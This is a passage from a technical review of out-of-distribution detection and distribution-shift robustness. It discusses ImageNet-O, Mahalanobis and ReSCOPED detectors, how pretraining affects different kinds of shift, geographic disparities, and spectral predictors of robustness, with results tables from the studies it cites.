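Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, to test this harder kind of detection. They took the full ImageNet dataset of about 22,000 classes and removed the 1,000 classes that ordinary ImageNet models learn. From the rest, they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those 1,000 classes, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks somewhat like a triceratops, one of the 1,000 classes.

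The familiar pictures are 10,000 validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 ImageNet classes. Chance AUPR is therefore 2,000/12,000, or about 16.7%.

| Network | AUPR |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365 | 14.9% |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-152 with SE | 18.7% |
| DeiT-small | 20.9% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
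| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

ResNet-50 scores below chance largely because it was used to choose the pictures. But AlexNet, which played no part in the selection, also scores below chance, so the pictures are hard for other networks too. Even for DeiT-base, an AUPR of 24.8% means that about three in four alarms are false, averaged over the levels of recall.

Larger networks did better within each family, though ResNet-152 beat ResNet-50 by only 1.8 points. SE added 1.3 points to ResNet-50 and about 0.7 to each of the larger ResNets. The transformers' lead over CNNs was small. DeiT-small beat the similarly sized Res2Net-50 by 1.4 points, and DeiT-base beat Res2Net-152 by 0.9.

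The gain from ImageNet-21K is hard to interpret because ImageNet-O images overlap with that collection. The pretrained network had probably trained on many of the pictures meant to be unfamiliar, with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on the 1,000 ordinary classes, since the test would otherwise become trivial. Yet the pretrained network reached only 21.9%. It seems that after fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes, its confidence reflected little of what it had learned about other classes.

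### Larger pretrained models

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got much better results at detecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the training data. They call this near-OOD detection, such as noticing CIFAR-10's cars and dogs after training on CIFAR-100, and separate it from far-OOD detection, such as noticing house numbers after the same training. Earlier methods reached an AUROC of about 99% on the house numbers but only 85% on CIFAR-10.

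Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several models on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Besides confidence, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features $f(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features vary within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. If the standard deviation is 5 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from the average has a squared distance of 1 along the first direction and 25 along the second.

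| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (CNN) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT R101x3 (CNN) | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 combined | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The best score is about the same as a human's. The researchers tried the task themselves and estimated their AUROC at 96%, and they only had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes.

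The transformer beat a CNN with similar in-distribution accuracy, but MLP-Mixer nearly matched the transformer without convolutions or self-attention. MLP-Mixer instead combines information across patches with ordinary layers whose weights are the same for every image. Self-attention therefore can't be the main reason the transformer beat the CNNs here. The larger CNN clearly beat the smaller one in this direction, but it did slightly worse when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one (94.6%, compared with 95.5%).

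The comparison lacks a vision transformer trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining added. The pretraining data also covered the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Even ordinary ImageNet has classes related to CIFAR-10's, and ImageNet-21K has many more. Pretraining on trucks may make it easier for a model to detect that a truck isn't one of its current classes.

Fort and colleagues' experiment on bacterial DNA has less of this problem. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested whether they could detect 60 classes discovered after 2016. This matters in practice because 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes. A CNN trained from scratch had an AUROC of 64.8% with the Mahalanobis distance, and a pretrained transformer had 77.5%. The pretraining used unlabelled DNA from the same benchmark, including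 bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 but not the 60 test classes. Architecture and pretraining both changed, so the gain may come from either.

A few examples of the unfamiliar inputs can help more than any of these changes. When Fort and colleagues gave the combined model one labelled picture from each CIFAR-10 class, its AUROC rose to 98.7%. This is useful when a developer can anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't test whether a model notices unforeseen ones.

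### Detection without fine-tuning

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested newer models and left their weights unchanged. They recorded a pretrained model's features for familiar inputs and fitted a detector to those features without using class labels. One such detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between an input's features and the average over all familiar inputs, instead of the averages for each class.

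The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small network to estimate how the density of familiar features changes from point to point. If $s(z)$ is the slope of the log density at features $z$, and $\kappa(z)$ is its total curvature, the detector computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

and flags inputs whose value is unusual. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = 100$. Typical points lie about 10 units from the centre, so $T$ is about 1. A point 15 units away gives 2.25. The centre itself gives 0, which is also unusual, because almost no points fall there even though the density is highest. The Mahalanobis distance would treat the centre as the most familiar point of all.

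Detection usually improved with size. These are the AUROCs with the Mahalanobis distance for three sizes of DINOv3 on images and three of Qwen3 on text (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters):

| Model family | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
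| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| DINOv3 | 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3 | User requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside its categories | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 | Film reviews (SST) | Text from other sources | 93.9% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

The gains were largest on the difficult near-OOD image tests. Size didn't help with house numbers, which even the smallest model detected almost perfectly. On film reviews, the much older BERT reached 96.5% and beat all three Qwen3 models.

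The choice of detector mattered less as models grew. On the two ImageNet tests, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points for the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.5 for the largest. With the largest model, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. That is close to the result for Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers, although their transformer separated unfamiliar pictures poorly before fine-tuning.

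Training also matters at a fixed size. Three generations of DINO with the same base-size design averaged 96.1%, 97.5% and 99.0% over nine image tests. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, one of the nine, the newest model, DINOv3, scored 92.3%, below DINOv2's 95.2%.

These models had probably seen most of the "unfamiliar" objects during pretraining, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the detectors work on objects that were also missing from pretraining. The detectors do identify inputs that don't belong with the task's data, which is what many users need. For example, before Qwen3-4B starts to answer a request, ReSCOPED can check the request in about 5 milliseconds.

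### Do detection and OOD accuracy improve together?

The same changes largely help in image models. Accuracy on ImageNet-A and AUPR on ImageNet-O have a correlation of about 0.94 across the 27 networks for which Hendrycks and colleagues report both. This may be partly because both datasets consist of pictures that fooled a ResNet-50, and because networks that are better in general tend to do better on both.

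In the text experiments, accuracy under distribution shift was less closely related to how well a model detected unfamiliar inputs. After training on SST-2, a convolutional network and an LSTM, both using GloVe, were about equally accurate on the longer IMDb reviews (81.0% and 82.1%), but their average FAR95 was 63.1% and 85.4%. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on IMDb but raised more false alarms than BERT.

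CLIP is a clearer exception. It is far more accurate than ordinary ImageNet models under many natural shifts, but when Fort and colleagues gave it only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures was 69.5%. A small CNN that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch reached 75.5%. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised CLIP's score to 94.7%. CLIP could therefore recognise the unfamiliar objects, but its confidence in the familiar classes was a poor way to detect them.

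## Does a gain on one kind of shift carry over to others?

A gain on one kind of shift often doesn't carry over to others. Pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike anything in its training data, but it usually helps much less with misleading patterns in that data. Models have also improved faster on variants of ImageNet than on photographs of household objects from around the world.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) shows that the benefit of pretraining depends heavily on the test. The researchers fitted trends to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet against those trends. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none was more than 1.80 points above the trend, although the largest had a billion parameters and was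 pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish poor extrapolation from dataset bias. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from daytime photographs has to extrapolate when it is given photographs taken at night. Dataset bias can cause errors even when nothing in the picture is new. If 90% of the cats in the training data were indoors and 90% of the dogs were outdoors, the classifier may mistake a cat in a garden for a dog, even though its training data included some cats in gardens.

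They call a shift out-of-support if it includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, and in-support if it doesn't. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

The rule comes from a result about logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions, which form a subspace $W$. Gradient descent then ends at the weights

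$$\hat{w} = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and the second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. For an input $x$ inside $W$, the second term adds nothing to $\hat{w}^\top x$, so the starting weights can't affect the answer. For an input outside $W$, they can. The two-weight model of turtles and tortoises was a small case of this.

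The proof requires the training data to determine a single best set of weights within $W$, which they usually don't for large networks.

### Testing the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on networks by making four artificial shifts from ImageNet. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, and compared them with the same design trained from scratch:

| Shift | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
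|---|---|---|
| A colour tint matches the label in training but not in the test | In-support | Close to zero |
| Classes change in frequency | In-support | Close to zero |
| Test images have random tints, which training images lack | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Test images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Making the biases stronger or weaker didn't change the in-support results. The trend in this experiment came from different stages of one training run, so it is a less thorough baseline than the 78 separate models.

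The result for class frequency seems to conflict with the 2019 study by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, in which pretraining greatly reduced the harm from imbalanced classes. They measured raw error on small datasets, and their rarest classes had few examples. Pretraining may have helped mainly by letting the network learn those classes from fewer examples.

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set. They used it to split each test set into familiar pictures, which resembled ImageNet's, and unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar pictures.

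Model size, self-attention and pretraining made very little difference on ImageNet-V2. The researchers suggest that models lose accuracy there because more of the pictures are hard, so better extrapolation would help little.

### Fine-tuning on a small, balanced dataset

If pretraining and bias correction fix different errors, using both should work better than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by combining pretraining with a method that retrains the last layer on data balanced across regions. They used FMoW, where models train on satellite images from 2002–2012 and are tested on images from 2016–2017, and measured accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst.

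Each of the two methods gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different mistakes, and the combination corrected most of the mistakes that each one corrected alone.

They then tried removing the bias from the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The researchers took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. In the final set of 64 pictures, age, gender and hairstyle were unrelated to hair colour.

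A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high average accuracy and high effective robustness on the worst group. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model recognised hair colour in men even though its fine-tuning data contained only women, which suggests that pretraining supplied the variety missing from the small dataset.

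Editing worked better than selecting equal numbers from each group, but it requires someone to know which feature should determine the label and to change only that feature. This is fairly easy for hair colour but would be much harder for a tumour on a tissue slide.

### Can pretraining help with bias after all?

Waterbirds is a partial exception. Its test pictures contain no new combinations of bird and background, yet Ghosal and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ordinary ImageNet greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

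In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) found the same for a vision transformer, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 76.3% to 88.5%. They had already corrected some of the bias by sampling every group equally during fine-tuning, but Ghosal's models improved without that correction.

One explanation is that the rare groups contain the information a model needs, but very little of it. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land. A model with better pretraining may learn more from such counterexamples, as the language models in Tu's experiments did.

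The measures also differ, since Liu and Ghosal report worst-group accuracy and Cohen-Wang's group reports effective robustness. The rule therefore works best when a bias has almost no counterexamples, or when the question is only about effective robustness.

### From ImageNet to other tasks

Robustness to the usual ImageNet shifts says little about robustness on other tasks. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 networks with nine pretrained architectures. They used 36 datasets from ten tasks, which gave 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset. ID and OOD accuracy were related in four ways:

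- On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy.
- On others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies.
- On some, every network had very low OOD accuracy, however well it did on ID data.
- On the rest, there was no clear relation.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall consistently as ID accuracy rose, although Teney and colleagues did. Wenzel's group may have missed the pattern because their networks were too similar. They used a few training settings, chosen in advance to include the best ones, whereas Teney's group deliberately trained classifiers that relied on different features.

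Wenzel and colleagues looked for what predicts the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy doesn't explain. The best predictor they found was a network's accuracy on *other* shifted datasets from the same task. Its accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets was little better as a predictor than its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Robustness seems to carry over to some extent between shifts of the same task, so a developer can learn more from an imperfect OOD test of the actual task than from ImageNet-R.

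However, the networks had almost no effective robustness on the ImageNet shifts, because their accuracy on shifted images was almost perfectly correlated with their accuracy on ordinary ones. The study therefore can't show whether an advantage as large as CLIP's would carry over.

The three kinds of transformer had the lowest average OOD errors. ViT-B and ResNet-50 both had an ID error of 12.4%, but ViT-B's OOD error was 38.4% and ResNet-50's was 40.6%. Self-attention may not be the cause of ViT-B's lower OOD error, because ViT-B was trained on more images and the pretraining recipes differed. The comparison also left out newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt.

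### Do better models make different mistakes?

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, studied which kinds of picture models get wrong. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of the same class, and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or an object blocking the view. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

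$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error on pictures with the factor}}{\text{error on all pictures}}.$$

A model that gets 16% of all pictures wrong and 32% of the partly blocked ones has an error ratio of 2 for blocking.

Across more than 2,200 models, the same three factors caused the most trouble, whatever the architecture or amount of training data: unusual texture, an unusual variety of the object (such as a rare dog breed) and objects blocking the view. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had error ratios slightly above 2 for these factors. Models trained on more data made fewer mistakes of every kind, but in similar proportions, although they improved more than others on objects blocked by people.

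These are all ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the study measures weaknesses on in-distribution data and can't show how models behave under a new shift. Wrong labels may also explain some of the similarity, because ImageNet's labels are least reliable for the same factors. The plots of accuracy on each factor cover 209 models, most of them convolutional.

Augmentation that makes a network more robust to one factor can make it less robust to another. In a controlled experiment in the same paper, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with different amounts of augmentation. Randomly changing the colours made the networks more robust to unusual colours and darkness, but less robust to unusual poses. Stronger cropping helped with poses and partial views, but made the networks worse on small objects.

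### Different strengths of the same shift

Even within one kind of shift, robustness at one strength may not carry over to another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, chose those that did best at the fourth level, and tested them on slightly stronger noise:

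| Network and training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Small CNN, VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

VREx is a training method that penalises differences in error between the training sets. The larger network did much better than the smaller one with ordinary training but much worse with VREx, so the benefit of size depended on the method. The two networks also differ in design. Even with ordinary training, the larger network lost over 40 points between levels 4 and 6.

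Pretraining made models less robust to noisy digits. Li and colleagues used clean digits to train a new last layer on CLIP and on models pretrained on ImageNet, then compared them with networks trained from scratch. All were about equally accurate on clean digits. With ResNet-50, the mildest noise reduced CLIP's accuracy by more than 40 points more than it reduced that of the network trained from scratch.

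At small angles, the pretrained models did slightly worse on rotated digits than networks trained from scratch, but at large angles they did much better. The researchers suspect that Gaussian noise is rare in the pretraining data, while rotated objects are more common. If so, pretraining helps a model extrapolate mainly to changes that its pretraining data covered.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to pretraining, because the networks trained from scratch could adapt all their layers to digits, while CLIP could adapt only its last one. Including slightly noisy digits in that last-layer training sometimes made pretrained models much more robust.

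Li's group also compared ImageNet and CLIP pretraining on noisy and low-resolution photographs of 15 kinds of bird. The ImageNet models were generally more robust, and their lead grew as image quality fell. But the photographs came from ImageNet classes, so these models had already learned to distinguish the birds from labelled examples.

### Photographs from around the world

Hendrycks's group never tested larger or pretrained models on its shopfront photographs. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two other geographic datasets. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. People photographed and labelled objects in their own homes.

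The researchers fitted a straight line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each test:

| Test | Points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 |

Accuracy on DollarStreet rose less than half as fast as on any other dataset. These slopes use plain percentages, so they depend partly on how well the weakest models did. If those models failed on almost every sketch but already recognised many household objects, they had more room to improve on sketches. The slopes therefore don't show that models are less robust to geography than to sketches.

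The differences between regions are stronger evidence. Richards and colleagues define a model's geographic disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions. ResNets had an average disparity of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best CLIP model had larger disparities, 17.0 and 6.5 points.

Better models were more accurate in both Africa and Europe, but on DollarStreet they improved almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. If, for example, accuracy rises from 30% to 50% in Europe and from 25% to 35% in Africa, users in both places benefit, but the disparity grows from 5 points to 15.

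The paper reports that the disparity on DollarStreet was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. But a very weak model makes mistakes everywhere, so it has little room for a large disparity. The comparison between ResNets and CLIP is more informative. CLIP was pretrained on far more data, but its disparity was no smaller. On GeoDE, better ImageNet accuracy didn't predict a larger or smaller disparity.

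In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative data reduced the disparity by over two-thirds on both datasets. This suggests that the models already had many of the features they needed, and that part of the problem was bias in how they used them.

### Satellites, hospitals and wildlife cameras

The best form of pretraining also changes from one task to another. Liu and colleagues trained 1,330 models on five shifted datasets, starting from seven pretrained networks. These are some of their results with ordinary training and data augmentation:

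| Pretrained network | Waterbirds, worst group | Satellite images, worst region | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.7% | 34.9% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 82.9% | 37.2% | 93.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 76.3% | 34.5% | 90.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K | 88.5% | 37.9% | 93.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 81.7% | 39.1% | 93.7% |

MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. It gave the best result on satellite images, but on Waterbirds it was almost 7 points behind ImageNet-21K pretraining. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since repeated runs on the satellite images varied by up to about 3 points.

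More pretraining data helped both architectures on all three datasets. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the transformer and ResNet-50 were almost equal on satellite images and tissue slides, so there is no evidence here that self-attention helps on those two. Liu's group didn't train any networks from random weights, so their results can't show how much pretraining helps compared with none.

Results on the tissue slides need particular caution. *WILDS* warns that its version of Camelyon17 has only one OOD test hospital, and that accuracy can vary a lot between places. A network that does well on slides from that hospital might still fail on slides from another.

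Miller's group found that ImageNet pretraining made networks much more robust on camera-trap images than training from scratch did, as Ramanujan and colleagues note. The same was not true on satellite images. Cohen-Wang's group did find a gain on satellite images, but they used CLIP, and the gain was in accuracy in the worst region, not average accuracy.

### Can a model's weights predict its robustness?

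A general predictor of robustness would let developers compare models before collecting test data. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the pretrained weights of 116 models covering seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and proteins.

A weight matrix $W$ stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. One of the statistics in the study is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value:

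$$\mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

Four singular values of 1 give a stable rank of 4. If one of them is 4 instead, the stable rank is 19/16, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. The paper's theory predicts that a model loses more accuracy under shift if its features spread over more directions.

No single statistic correlated well with lost accuracy across all the models. The researchers divided the models into 15 groups, each sharing an architecture and pretraining method, and chose the best statistic for each group. The average strength of the correlation rose from 0.245 for all models together to 0.824 within groups. The correlation could also change direction, as a higher average stable rank went with larger accuracy losses in BERT-like language models but smaller ones in similar models for proteins.

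Bae and colleagues report that the chosen statistics correctly ordered 92% of 454 pairs of models by robustness. This figure is in-sample, because they chose each group's statistic using the same models. Each group has only 5 to 16 models, so a statistic can fit well by luck. In a group of five, an unrelated statistic has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking the models perfectly in either direction. With seven unrelated statistics, there is about an 11% chance that at least one does so.

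The researchers also recorded predictions for three new families before testing them, and the predicted direction was right each time. The test on 11 models of brain recordings is reasonable evidence, but the protein and DNA tests each compared only two models, and the predicted winner was the larger one both times. Parameter count alone did at least as well as the chosen statistic in six of the 15 groups.

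They also tried to improve robustness by restricting language models' features to fewer directions, which reduced the ID/OOD gap by 24% while keeping 87.5% of ID accuracy. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy would fall to 70% and about 55%. The gap would be smaller, but the model would get more answers wrong on both tests.

Each group was tested on only one shift, so the study can't show whether a model that is robust to one shift is robust to another.

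### The four changes by type of shift

In this table, "helps" always means that better ordinary accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain, whereas a plus in Hendrycks's table doesn't always mean this. "Mixed" means that results conflict or that nobody separated the gain from the improvement in ordinary accuracy, and "untested" means that none of these studies isolated the change. The last column compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch, so most of its entries also reflect extra data.

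| Shift | Larger model | Self-attention | More or more varied pretraining data | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and other corruptions | Mixed: helped on noisy digits with ordinary training, hurt with VREx (Li and colleagues) | Mixed: transformers beat older CNNs (Bai) but not newer ones (Wang) | Mixed: fewer errors on ImageNet-C (Hendrycks), but CLIP lost to ImageNet models on degraded bird photographs (Li and colleagues) | Mixed: helped on ImageNet-C (Hendrycks), hurt on noisy digits (Li and colleagues) |
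| Drawings and sketches | Mixed: fewer errors (Hendrycks), but much of the gain follows the trend (Taori) | Mixed: newer CNNs beat transformers (Wang) | Helps, if the data include drawings (Mayilvahanan) | Helps some models on ImageNet-Sketch (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) |
| New photographs like the old ones (ImageNet-V2) | No help: standard models follow one line (Taori) | No help: ConvNeXt and Swin score about the same (Pinto) | Mixed: CLIP loses less accuracy (Fang), but its lead depends on the ID test (Shi) | No help: at most 1.80 points (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) |
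| Unusual photographs (ObjectNet, ImageNet-A) | Mixed: higher scores on ImageNet-A, along with better ordinary accuracy (Hendrycks) | Mixed: a transformer led on ImageNet-A (Wang), but ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B (Pinto) | Helps: CLIP kept its accuracy without similar training pictures (Mayilvahanan) | Helps on ObjectNet (Andreassen) |
| Household objects in other regions | No help: scaling didn't close regional gaps (Richards and colleagues) | Untested | No help: CLIP's regional gaps were no smaller (Richards and colleagues) | Untested |
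| Satellite images from later years | Untested | No help with ImageNet-21K pretraining (Liu and colleagues) | Mixed: gains of 2–3 points, close to the variation between runs (Liu and colleagues) | Mixed: helped in the worst region (Cohen-Wang and colleagues), not on average (Miller) |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Untested | No help with ImageNet-21K pretraining (Liu and colleagues) | Helps, at one test hospital (Liu and colleagues) | Untested |
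| New wildlife cameras | Untested | Untested | Helps: more images raised effective robustness (Ramanujan and colleagues) | Helps (Miller) |
| Misleading features in images | Mixed: hurt with reweighting (Sagawa), not with ordinary training (Pham) | Mixed: the better architecture depended on the pretraining data (Ghosal) | Helps on Waterbirds (Liu and colleagues; Ghosal) | No help on CelebA or misleading tints (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) |
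| Text from a new source | No help: size barely related to effective robustness (Awadalla) | Untested | Helps: RoBERTa beat BERT Large, though its training also differed (Hendrycks) | Untested |
| Misleading word overlap in text | Mixed: helped on HANS, little effect on PAWS (Tu) | No help without pretraining (Tu) | Mixed: helped on HANS, little effect on PAWS (Tu) | Mixed: helped on HANS, hurt on PAWS (Tu) |
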